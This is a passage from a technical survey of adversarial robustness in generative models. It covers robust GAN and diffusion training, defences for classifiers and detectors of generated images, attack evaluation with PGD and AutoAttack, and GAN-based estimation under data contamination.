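| Ordinary | 5.77 | 7.76 | 5.70 | 8.08 |
| Random noise of the same size | 5.82 | 7.75 | 5.76 | 8.03 |
| Robust generator only | 5.89 | 7.86 | 5.80 | 8.11 |
| Robust discriminator only | 5.87 | 8.01 | 6.02 | 8.23 |
| Both | 5.91 | 8.25 | 6.11 | 8.40 |

The robust discriminator gave the larger gain in three of the four GANs. In the residual network, the generator's part added 0.10 on its own, which is within the reported spread of about 0.13. The two parts together added 0.49, more than the sum of their separate gains. Random noise had almost no effect, so the direction of the perturbation matters. But the discriminator-only runs perturbed real and generated images together, so the table doesn't show which of the two produced the gain.

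The overall gains are also small compared with the differences between implementations. Liu and colleagues cite another group's FID of 18.8 for an ordinary WGAN-GP with a residual network, which is better than RGAN's 19.79. RGAN also had three extra settings to tune.

### Worst-case latent noise

To test the generator's part directly, Zhang and colleagues generated 50,000 images from ordinary noise and 50,000 from worst-case noise, five times for each model. Worst-case noise lowered the Inception Score of almost every ordinary GAN, but the RGAN versions scored about the same on both kinds of noise.

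A user who draws ordinary Gaussian noise faces no adversary, so robustness to worst-case noise matters only if ordinary draws sometimes land on vectors that the generator handles badly. They could, because moving a typical vector by 0.01, as in training, barely changes its probability. However, Zhang and colleagues' plot shows the worst-case noise spreading into regions where Gaussian noise is rare. A move of 0.01 could not take it there, so the plot probably used larger perturbations than the training did, and perhaps the test did too.

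RGAN's search over latent noise may make the generator worse at producing rare events. The search finds the noise vectors whose outputs the discriminator scores lowest, and training then changes those outputs. If the training data contain only one record storm, the discriminator may score a generated storm as low as a generated sensor fault. Training would then make both look more like ordinary weather, and the Inception Score would not show that the extreme storms were missing.

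### Does the stated optimum recover the data?

In the original GAN, the generator does best when its distribution p_g equals the real distribution p_r. Zhang and colleagues prove a different condition for RGAN:

(1 − λ)·p_r + λ·p_r′ = (1 − λ)·p_g + λ·p_g′

Here p_r′ and p_g′ are the worst-case distributions within the Wasserstein balls around p_r and p_g. p_r′ and p_g′ can match when p_g equals p_r, but they can also match when the generator is wrong.

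Suppose half of all real days bring 10 mm of rain and half bring 12 mm, while the generator produces 10 mm on only 45% of days. Let the adversary move a quarter of the real days from 10 to 12 mm, which leaves 25% at 10. Let it also move a quarter of the generated days from 12 to 10 mm, which puts 70% at 10. With λ = 0.1, the share of 10 mm days is

- real side: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 25% = 47.5%
- generated side: 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 70% = 47.5%

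The mixtures are identical, so the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Every shift then gives the same loss, so these two shifts both qualify as worst cases. Each moves a quarter of the days by 2 mm, which makes the average squared distance 1, so both are allowed within a ball of radius 1. The generator has therefore reached the stated optimum even though it produces the wrong rainfall.

The two mixtures can match only if p_r and p_g differ on at most λ/(1 − λ) of the total probability, which is one ninth at λ = 0.1. A small ball also prevents the adversary from concealing a missing record storm, because that would require moving ordinary days a long way. The condition therefore allows small local errors more easily than a missing distant extreme.

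### What the generalization theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues' main theorems concern generalization, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on the whole distribution. For the discriminator, let V be the best objective value on the whole distribution and Vₙ the best value on n training samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Vₙ − V| ≤ γσ + (1 − γ)τ + M·√( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

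The proof divides the data space into K cells, and the loss varies by at most τ within each cell. M is the largest possible loss, σ is the largest difference in loss between a training sample and a perturbed training sample, and γ is the share of the data that lies within the perturbation radius of a training sample. An ordinary GAN has the same bound with its own σ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RGAN's σ is no larger, because RGAN trains on perturbed samples, and that its bound is therefore at least as tight.

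A tighter upper bound does not imply a smaller gap. If the bounds are 0.3 for RGAN and 0.5 for the ordinary GAN, the actual gap could still be 0.2 for RGAN and 0.1 for the ordinary GAN. A small gap also does not guarantee good samples. A discriminator with a constant output has a gap of zero, but it cannot train a generator.

The comparison of the two σ values is also flawed. Training lowers the average loss over all samples, but the proof applies the resulting inequality to each sample separately, and σ is a maximum. For example, two training samples might both have a loss of 0.1 under either discriminator. If the ordinary discriminator's loss is 1.0 on both perturbed versions, its σ is 0.9. If RGAN's losses on them are 0.2 and 1.5, its average is lower, at 0.85, but its σ is higher, at 1.4.

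The last term of the bound is probably too large for the theorem to be much use for images. With 50,000 training images, the term exceeds M once K passes about 36,000, but the gap itself can never exceed M. To keep the term below a tenth of M, at most about 360 cells would have to cover every possible image, with the loss nearly constant within each cell.

#### The "small enough" radius

The theorem also requires that no two samples with different labels lie within the perturbation radius of each other. A discriminator's labels are "real" and "generated", so no generated image may lie within the radius of a real one. This condition becomes harder to satisfy as the generator improves. In the Dirac-GAN, where real data are at 0 and generated data at t, the radius must be smaller than |t|, so it has to shrink to zero as training succeeds. For a perfect generator, no positive radius works, because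 generated images can appear arbitrarily close to real ones.

Zhang and colleagues state that their radius was small enough in practice, but they did not measure how close the real and generated images came. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the −1 to 1 scale, so two unrelated photographs are typically about 39 apart. A perturbation of 4 covers about a tenth of that distance. That may be small enough to keep unrelated photographs distinct, but it doesn't show that the radius is small enough for a good generator, whose images may be much closer to real ones. They acknowledge in their appendix that too large a radius trains the discriminator on wrong labels.

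The 2020 appendix revises the theorem to use the same γ for both GANs. The original allowed different values, in which case a smaller σ does not guarantee a tighter bound. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, Zhang and colleagues still say the tighter bound ensures RGAN's theoretical superiority.

### Perturbing only the real data

Liu and colleagues start from what happens to a generated sample when the generator's weights change. If the learning rate is η, one update moves the sample by approximately

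G′(z) − G(z) ≈ −η · J · Jᵀ · ∇V

where J describes how the sample depends on the generator's weights and ∇V is the gradient of the objective with respect to the sample. An attack on the discriminator would move the sample along −∇V. The matrix J·Jᵀ can bend that direction but never reverse it, so the new sample resembles an adversarial example. The discriminator then trains on such samples in later rounds. Real samples receive no comparable treatment because they never move.

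The argument is only approximate, because a real update averages over a batch, so other samples also influence where each one moves, and the next round draws new noise. Liu and colleagues accept that this makes the built-in attack weaker than a deliberate one. They reply that the generator supplies unlimited new samples, whereas real images are limited and a shortage of training data makes a classifier easier to fool.

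Their experiments confirm that ordinary discriminators are fragile around real data. A perturbation of 1/255 per value reduced one discriminator's accuracy on real images from 98% to 50%. Liu and colleagues' method, AS-GAN, raised the accuracy under attack to 93%. Each of its training rounds has four steps:

1. Update the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images.
2. Use the gradient from that update to perturb the real images: x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓV).
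3. Update the discriminator again, with x̂ in place of x.
4. Update the generator as usual.

Step 2 costs little because the first update has already computed the gradient. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of a DCGAN:

| Perturbed samples | FID | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.60 | 19.83 |
| Real | 26.54 | 26.40 |
| Real and generated | 26.24 | 30.58 |

The first two scores match those Liu and colleagues list elsewhere for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. Perturbing real images lowered FID by 2.06 and added a third to the training time, although they put the overhead at about a quarter. Perturbing generated images as well lowered FID by only another 0.30 and added a further 16% to the time. They did not test perturbing generated images alone. The second perturbation may have helped little because the first had already made the discriminator robust,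 and the order could matter less than the table suggests.

On CIFAR-10, updating the discriminator twice on unperturbed images gave about the same FID as ordinary training, and Gaussian perturbations made it slightly worse, so neither extra updates nor random noise explains AS-GAN's improvement. Adversarial perturbations of 0.5/255 to 3/255 per value helped, but 4/255 did worse than no perturbation because the discriminator was learning to accept visibly degraded images as real. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.87, well below RGAN's 4. RGAN may tolerate larger perturbations because it gives perturbed images a weight of 0.1, whereas AS-GAN gives them a full update.

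At its usual size of 1/255, AS-GAN's attack is small enough for the linear approximation, which turns it into a penalty of

ε · E‖∇ log D(x)‖₁

on real data, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. This is a close relative of R1, but it needs no gradient of a gradient. An epoch took 26.4 seconds, compared with 31.6 for a gradient penalty. The resemblance also explains why the attack added little to a WGAN-GP, whose penalty already limits the gradient: FID fell only from 37.22 to 36.62.

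The largest gains came where ordinary training was going badly. On celebrity faces, AS-GAN lowered a DCGAN's FID from 20.45 to 10.90. On bedroom photographs, it lowered an ordinary residual GAN's FID from 175.70 to 45.96. Adding spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, reduced this to 8.00. Liu and colleagues did not test spectral normalization without the attack on those photographs, so it is unknown how much the attack contributed to the final score.

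Huang and colleagues' StackedMNIST runs diverged with R1 alone and became stable when R2 was added, which contradicts the claim that generated samples need no separate treatment. AS-GAN's small extra gain came from one network that was already training successfully. Perturbing real data is a reasonable first choice when computing time is short, but a training run that diverges also needs robustness around generated samples. The case for perturbing the latent noise is weaker. Liu and colleagues left it out because they expected a generator to be less fragile than a discriminator, and in RGAN's ablation, perturbing the noise alone gave only small gains.

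### Adversarial training for diffusion models

A diffusion model has no discriminator, but it has a robustness problem of its own. In training, the network receives a real image x₀ mixed with Gaussian noise e:

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · e

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, and the network learns to predict e. After the first step of generation, the model's input is its own previous output, so errors can make that input unlike the data the model was trained on.

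Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, treated this mismatch as a worst-case problem. They considered all input distributions close to the training one, measured by KL divergence instead of Wasserstein distance, and derived a practical objective:

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ η of ‖ e_θ(xₜ + δ, t) − e − δ/√(1 − a) ‖² ]

Here e_θ is the network's prediction. The perturbation δ appears in both the input and the target, so the network is trained to predict it as additional noise. For a one-pixel image with x₀ = 10, a = 0.64 and e = 1, the noisy input is xₜ = 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6. A perturbation of 0.3 moves the input to 8.9, and the target becomes 1 + 0.3/0.6 = 1.5. Removing that much noise gives (8.9 − 0.6 × 1.5)/0.8 = 10, the correct image. With the original target of 1, the result would be 10.375.

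PGD would need several extra passes for each update of the network. Wang and colleagues instead used each backward pass twice, to update both δ and the weights, which made training 2.6 times as fast. They fine-tuned existing models and measured FID at different numbers of generation steps:

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | ImageNet, 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
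| None | 37.99 | 22.62 | 4.55 | 76.92 | 27.63 | 5.30 |
| Ordinary | 36.91 | 21.94 | 4.34 | 78.87 | 27.82 | 5.26 |
| Gaussian perturbation | 47.57 | 20.09 | 3.42 | 67.12 | 22.60 | 3.83 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 37.15 | 15.88 | 3.34 | 45.65 | 19.18 | 4.01 |

Adversarial fine-tuning did best in four of the six columns. Its advantage was usually larger with few steps, when each step covers more distance and errors are greater, but ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead at five steps on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian method leaves the target at e, so some of the difference between it and adversarial fine-tuning may come from the corrected target rather than the search for a worst case.

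Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, separated these two effects. They first required the output to stay unchanged under a small perturbation, a rule that suits a discriminator, but this ruined the diffusion model, giving an FID of 356.9 on CIFAR-10. They then required the output to change by the amount of noise added, and compared random and adversarial perturbations under this rule. When 90% of the training images contained Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, FID against clean images was 79.21 with random perturbations and 24.70 with adversarial ones, so the worst-case search helped even when the training target was the same.

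Briglia and colleagues report that, on clean data, the method worsened FID from 7.2 to 28.68 and made the generated images smoother, with less background detail. Wang and colleagues saw no such damage, perhaps because they used much smaller perturbations. Their δ had a maximum length of 2.5, compared with about 15 for Briglia and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 image when noise made up a quarter of the mixture.

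The smoothing is a concern for anyone who needs to generate rare events. In tests on three-dimensional data, Briglia and colleagues scattered false points around the true distribution, and their model's samples ended up closer to the centre than an ordinary model's. The training method had no information about which points were false, so a genuine extreme at the same distance would have influenced the model just as weakly.

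## Does robust GAN training protect against a deliberate attacker?

RGAN and AS-GAN perturb inputs during training to improve the images they generate. Their discriminators are training aids that developers usually discard once the generator works. Defending a deployed model is harder, because its outputs must stay correct while an attacker who knows the model, and perhaps the defence too, searches for inputs that break it. A weak attack such as FGSM can be enough to improve a GAN, but a defence has to withstand the strongest attack available.

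The theorems on robust discriminators don't apply well to a deliberate attacker. Robustness in expectation allows the scores of a few samples to change sharply, and an attacker can choose those samples.

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of either and may only be able to send inputs and observe the outputs.

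### Rob-GAN

In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) tried to improve the generator and defend a classifier at the same time. They had noticed that adversarial training protects a classifier near its training images but much less near new ones. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image settled at a low level on training images but kept growing on test images. A generator could supply new images for the classifier to train on.

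Rob-GAN's discriminator has one output that estimates whether an image is real and another that assigns it to a class, such as "horse". The generator receives noise and a class label. In each round, PGD perturbs the real images to fool the discriminator, which then trains on these and on unperturbed generated images. The generator trains as usual.

This design comes from an earlier system, AC-GAN, in which both networks learn to classify real and generated images correctly. That causes trouble when the generator is still poor. If it produces a grey smear for the label "horse", the discriminator has to learn that the smear is a horse. Liu and Hsieh therefore split the classification objective in two:

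C_real = E[log P(class | x)]

C_gen = E[log P(class | G(z))]

If S is the usual objective of distinguishing real from generated images, the discriminator maximizes S + C_real and the generator maximizes C_gen − S. Only the generator is now trained to make its horses recognizable.

After this joint training, a fine-tuning stage drops the real-or-generated task and trains the class output alone, to minimize

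E_real[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ] + λ · E_gen[ max over δ of ℓ(G(z) + δ, y) ]

Here ℓ is the classification loss and λ sets the weight of the generated images, which PGD now perturbs as well.

On CIFAR-10, Rob-GAN raised accuracy under a strong attack from 29.6%, for ordinary adversarial training, to 36.4%. Liu and Hsieh also tested it on 143 ImageNet classes, with images of 64×64 pixels. Their images have values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so their perturbation sizes must be halved for comparison with other work:

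| Perturbation, as stated | On the usual scale | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.3/255 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| 0.02 | 2.6/255 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| 0.03 | 3.8/255 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

Rob-GAN was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training in every row, but its largest gain was on unperturbed images. At the largest perturbation, it kept 42% of its clean accuracy, compared with 41% for ordinary adversarial training. At the two smaller perturbations, it kept a smaller share than ordinary adversarial training did. On this dataset, the generated images mostly made the classifier better in general, which also raised its accuracy under attack.

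The generator benefited too. Liu and Hsieh report that the attack made GAN training converge three to seven times as fast, and Rob-GAN reached higher Inception Scores than a strong competitor on the ImageNet classes. The evidence for protection is weaker because their robustness tests used only PGD attacks, though they expected other gradient-based attacks to give the same results.

### What surviving an attack proves

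PGD can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists. The rainfall scorer from earlier, s(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ − 10, flags gauge A when the score is positive. Suppose its operator first rounds each reading to the nearest 5 mm. The day (22, 8) becomes (20, 10), scores −10 and passes. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient at this day is zero and PGD stays where it started. But the reading (24, 6), only 2 mm away at each gauge, rounds to (25, 5) and scores 5, so the scorer is still vulnerable to a small change that PGD misses.

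Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper limit on true robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the two main responses. One is a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, under which researchers try varied attacks, check that each has converged, and include adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence. The other is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD, and a third looks for the nearest point at which the classification changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hidden gradients are unlikely to inflate the result, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out.

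Adversarially trained models usually score only modestly lower under AutoAttack, the stronger test, than under PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the gap at about one percentage point. The gap can be far larger for other defences. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests feature squeezing, which compares a model's outputs on an image and on a simplified copy. On one detector of generated images, feature squeezing scored 97.95% under PGD and 0.44% under AutoAttack.

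AutoAttack is also limited because its fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimization loop for each input. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks often break such defences and that testing them properly takes a lot of computation. The remaining competitive models all use adversarial training.

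#### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. For the rainfall scorer without rounding, an error of up to ε at each gauge changes the score by at most 3ε. The day (22, 8) scores −4, so errors below 1.33 mm at each gauge cannot raise a flag.

For a deep network, the exact limit is hard to compute, and a certificate has to use an upper bound on how fast the score can change. If the best available bound for the rainfall scorer were 6ε, it would certify the day only up to 0.67 mm, although the day is in fact safe up to 1.33 mm. The three measures of robustness are therefore ordered:

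certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a particular attack

Randomized smoothing is a common way to certify large networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no small change to the input can change the result, but classifying so many copies is slow. Huang, Chen and Lin note that certified defences are often slow in this way or score worse under actual attacks than adversarially trained models. Rob-GAN has no certificate for its classifier or its generator. Sinha and colleagues' certificate limits the average loss over a Wasserstein ball, but doesn't guarantee the answer for any single input.

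### Generators as filters and as attackers

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa introduced in 2018, places a trained generator in front of a classifier. For each incoming image x, it searches for the noise vector z that minimizes ‖x − G(z)‖² and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. If the generator can produce only natural images, this projection should remove any adversarial noise.

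Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, observe that the original tests of Defense-GAN covered only FGSM and one other attack, which left its strength against multi-step attacks unclear. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already found that projection does not guarantee protection, because some images that the generator can produce are themselves misclassified, and a perfect projection would leave them unchanged. Defense-GAN's search for a projection is imperfect and alters these images, so the attack they ran against the complete system succeeded only 45% of the time on handwritten digits.

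Projection can also distort genuine readings when nobody is attacking. If a rainfall generator has never learned to produce a record storm, its nearest output to a true reading of (212, 195) may be a much milder day, and a flood model behind the filter would receive that milder day instead.

Later researchers replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it. Huang, Chen and Lin report that the method is slow and that adaptive attacks can exploit its reliance on randomness. Work on this approach continues, for example in *NADD* (2026).

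A generator can also play the attacker. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained one to produce perturbations instead of images, in a game against a classifier D:

min over D, max over G: E[ ℓ(D(x), y) + λ · ℓ(D(x + ε·G(x)), y) ]

PGD searches separately for each image, whereas this generator uses one set of weights for all images, so it can at best match the exact worst case and may fall well short. Wang and Yu intended their method mainly to defend against black-box attacks, where it performed about as well as adversarial training with PGD. Baytaş and Deb judge that it was no better than PGD training under attack but much more accurate on unperturbed images.

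### From GAN samples to diffusion samples

Rob-GAN's other idea, adding generated images to adversarial training, has lasted much better than Defense-GAN. The generated images now come from diffusion models. Huang, Chen and Lin list results for this recipe on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per value:

| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
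| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The runs differ in network and training time, so the number of images does not explain the whole gain. The middle two rows use the same network, but the run with 20 million images trained for three times as many epochs. Still, CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and the pattern fits Liu and Hsieh's claim that adversarial training suffers from a shortage of data.

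Bartoldson and colleagues extended the recipe to 300 million generated images and reached 74%. They also varied the quality of the images (FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54) and found that better images made the classifier more robust. This gives a reason to prefer diffusion models, but neither team tested GAN samples alongside them. The set with the best FID came from a diffusion model guided by a discriminator, so it still relied on a component found in GANs. Huang, Chen and Lin are less sure that image quality is the main cause. They suspect it may also matter that diffusion samples are easier to classify than real photographs.

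They also used the diffusion model in a second way, by training the classifier to match its internal features. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71% with no generated images, and from 71.31% to 72.03% for a transformer trained with 50 million generated images.

#### The current record

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed RobustBench in July 2026. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attacker with full access could therefore turn correct answers into wrong ones for about 18 images per hundred. The 98 models on that list date from 2018 to 2024, so the record has stood for about two years. The leading model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network's internal features after training. Under a 50-step PGD attack, the model scored 78.21%, almost three points more than under AutoAttack.

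Rob-GAN scored 57.43% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a perturbation of 5.1/255. RobustBench lists a model from 2019 at 59.53% under a stronger attack, AutoAttack, and a larger perturbation of 8/255. Rob-GAN was therefore probably well behind the best defences of its time.

Robust models are also less accurate. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, and Bunzel found that robust models trail it by 12 percentage points on average. Part of that gap arises because some robust models use older or smaller networks. They trail ordinary versions of the same or similar networks by an average of 7.6 points.

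Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computing power developers use. In a small human study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some perturbations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. A model could therefore score 100% only by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

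A high score applies only to the kind of perturbation tested. In Huang, Chen and Lin's results, the WideResNet-70-16 from the table scored 89.71% when the attacker could change every value by up to 2/255. Accuracy fell to 69.78% when the attacker could change values by any amount, as long as the Euclidean length of the whole change was at most 0.5. Spread evenly, a change of that length would alter each value by only 2.3/255, so most of the extra loss of accuracy came from concentrating the change on part of the image.

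### Detectors of generated images

A detector that separates photographs from AI-generated images does nearly the same job as a GAN's discriminator, unlike a classifier of animals and vehicles. Adversarial training has worked badly on such detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried several versions of it on four detectors, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The results below are for images from ProGAN, a 2017 GAN. Among the detectors, CNNSpot learns traces that generators leave in images, and UnivFD classifies features from a large pretrained network. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions under attack.

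| Detector | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Ordinary | 99.89% | 0% | 0% |
| CNNSpot | PGD | 50.63% | 49.9% | 44.18% |
| UnivFD | Ordinary | 98.76% | 0% | 0% |
| UnivFD | PGD | 69.61% | 0% | 0% |
| UnivFD | TRADES | 95.49% | 0% | 0.06% |

With PGD training, CNNSpot's loss did not converge and its accuracy fell to chance. Its apparent robustness is not evidence of protection, since a detector that labels every image real also scores 50% and no attack can change its answer. UnivFD, trained with TRADES, still recognized clean images but had almost no protection against PGD or AutoAttack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the collapse seen in CNNSpot as universal, but their own UnivFD results do not fit that description.

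They trained the same kind of network to distinguish dogs from cats, and there adversarial training did not collapse. To explain the difference, they used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Z is the network's internal representation of a clean image, ΔZ the change that an attack causes, and Y the true label, then approximately

I(Z + ΔZ; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

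Adversarial training is meant to raise the left side. For dogs and cats, the first term on the right rose during training. For generated images it stayed near zero, so the representation carried almost no information about whether an image was real. This describes the collapse precisely but doesn't explain why it happens in only one of the two tasks.

The reason may be that real and generated images differ too little. Dogs and cats differ in shape, which a change of 8/255 per value cannot alter, but a good generated image may differ from a plausible photograph only in faint textures. If a perturbation within the limit can erase those textures, the result is in effect a real image, and no detector can classify it as generated while still classifying real images correctly. RGAN's generalization theorem has the same difficulty, because it requires real and generated images to stay further apart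 than the perturbation radius. This reason would also explain why adversarial training worked for AS-GAN's discriminator, which faced much smaller perturbations and a fairly weak generator.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no training. It flags answers that have suspiciously high or low confidence, or that change too much when the image is blurred, cropped and flipped, and then reverses them. On CNNSpot it scored 98.9% on clean images and 100% under PGD. The higher score under attack is a warning sign, because it suggests that PGD produced wrong answers with such high confidence that they were easy to spot and reverse. Against two gentler attacks meant to avoid this, the average was 91.45% for CNNSpot on ProGAN images but 57.78% for UnivFD on a more varied collection. Even these figures may be too high, because neither attack targeted the complete defence.

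*RAID* (2025) attacked seven other detectors and found a general lack of robustness, including among those that did well on unperturbed images. Perturbations made for one detector mostly carried over to others with a similar architecture. Detectors that require no training are also vulnerable. Some of them pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and treat an unusually accurate reconstruction as a sign that the image is generated. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) made generated images pass as real by increasing the reconstruction error with changes too small to see. The same images also fooled other detectors of this type.

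### Attacks through the generator's own input

An attacker might also target a deployed generator. The attacker has no input to change if the operator draws the latent noise privately. But if users can supply the noise, robustness to small perturbations offers little protection, because a user can submit a vector far from any ordinary one. RGAN's test with worst-case noise measured average image quality. It did not test whether someone could find a vector that produces a particular harmful or misleading output.

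The small-perturbation limit makes more sense for a generator that takes an image as input. A hospital might use one to sharpen scans, for example, and an attacker could invisibly alter a scan before it reaches the generator. Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to diffusion models, but they evaluated it by image quality, not by resistance to an attacker, so their results don't show whether it would protect against this attack either.

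A generator can also be used to attack another model. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) used existing detectors as critics to steer an image generator toward images that the detectors misclassify. These images evaded detection and looked realistic, whereas images perturbed with PGD differed visibly from natural ones. The method creates new images instead of altering existing ones, so a limit on pixel changes does not apply to it, and a detector that is robust within such a limit could still fail.

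## What if the training data or the discriminator's feedback is corrupted?

The attacks described so far alter the inputs of a network trained on uncorrupted data. Errors can also enter the training data or the discriminator's feedback to the generator.

### Small errors everywhere, or large errors in a few rows

A rain gauge that reads 0.1 mm too high every day corrupts every row slightly. A gauge that jams on one day in a hundred leaves 99% of the rows intact and can corrupt the rest by any amount. Statisticians describe the jammed gauge with Huber's contamination model,

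P = (1 − ε)·P_clean + ε·Q

where ε is now the contaminated fraction and Q can be any distribution. The natural measure for this kind of error is total variation, the smallest share of probability mass that has to move, over any distance, to turn one distribution into another.

| Corruption | Wasserstein distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the mass moves by 1,000 mm | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.01 |
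| All of the mass moves by 0.1 mm | 0.1 | up to 1 |

Total variation is 1 in the second row if the clean record contains only whole millimetres, because a value such as 10.1 never occurs in it. It is much lower for a smooth, wide distribution, about 0.004 for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 mm.

A Wasserstein ball of radius 1 covers the slightly inaccurate gauge but not the 1% of wild readings. Raising the radius to 10 would cover both but also let the adversary move every day's rainfall by 10 mm. With the squared distances that Sinha and colleagues use, the radius would have to be 10,000, enough to move every day's rainfall by 100 mm. RGAN starts from such a ball, so it offers little protection against a few wild rows. Conversely, a method that discards 1% of the rows cannot correct a gauge that reads too high in all of them.

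*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) builds a single set of distributions that allows both kinds of error. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that the outliers in this set are better understood as part of the test data than of the training data, so the set may model corrupted training data poorly.

### Finding the centre of contaminated data

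Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the first guarantee for GANs under Huber contamination. Their main problem is to find the centre θ of a p-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance in every direction. The sample mean fails because 1% of readings at 1,000 would shift it by about 10. Tukey's multidimensional median withstands the contamination, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with p. Gao and colleagues used a GAN whose generator only adds a vector η to Gaussian noise, so training the generator means choosing η.

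This can work because contamination leaves the data within ε of the clean distribution in total variation, wherever the bad readings lie. The Gaussian with the best-fitting η is at least as close to the data, so it is within 2ε of the clean distribution. Shifting a unit Gaussian by a small amount δ changes it by about 0.4δ in total variation, so the error in η is at most about 5ε. With 1% contamination that is 0.05, even if the bad readings are at a million.

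For n samples, Gao and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

‖η − θ‖² ≤ C · max(p/n, ε²)

for some constant C, provided that p/n and ε are small. No estimator can achieve a better rate. In one of their experiments p was 100 and ε was 0.2, so ε² was 0.04. The term p/n falls to that level at 2,500 samples, and beyond this point more data do not improve the guarantee.

The theorem covers a GAN based on total variation, which is hard to train. When 80% of the data lie around 1 and 20% around 10, the discriminator can get stuck at a poor solution whose gradient keeps pushing the generator toward the contamination. The original GAN loss trains more reliably, but it is robust only if the discriminator has a hidden layer. Without one, the discriminator can compare only the averages of the real and generated data, so the generator does best by matching the contaminated mean. That mean is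 2.8 in this example, and would be 0.8 + 0.2t if the contamination lay around t instead of 10. A hidden layer lets the discriminator compare averages of bounded functions of the data, and an outlier can change those averages only by a limited amount.

With the hidden layer, the estimate stayed close to 1 at every t that Gao and colleagues tried. The error was largest when the contamination lay fairly near the clean data, where it is hard to distinguish. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (2021) reports the same rise and fall in error for several robust divergences. It also proves that, with unlimited data, the error is of order ε for total variation and √ε for a class of related divergences. Minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which amounts to maximum likelihood, gives no such protection.

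The loss also determines which kind of corruption a GAN resists. *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (Liu and Loh, 2021) applies the same argument to Wasserstein distance. If the data lie within ε of the clean distribution, the best-fitting generator lies within 2ε of it. Liu and Loh proved that Wasserstein GANs achieve the best possible rate for several estimation problems under this contamination. But they cite a 2020 proof by Wu and colleagues that a Wasserstein GAN is not optimal for finding a centre under Huber contamination. These guarantees all assume that training finds the best generator and discriminator, which gradient descent may not do.

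Gao and colleagues extended their result to distributions with very heavy tails, including the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The guarantee still covers only the centre. Their method also estimates the distribution's shape, but they claim nothing about the accuracy of that estimate, so the theorem is of little help for generating extremes.

### Transport that can leave points behind

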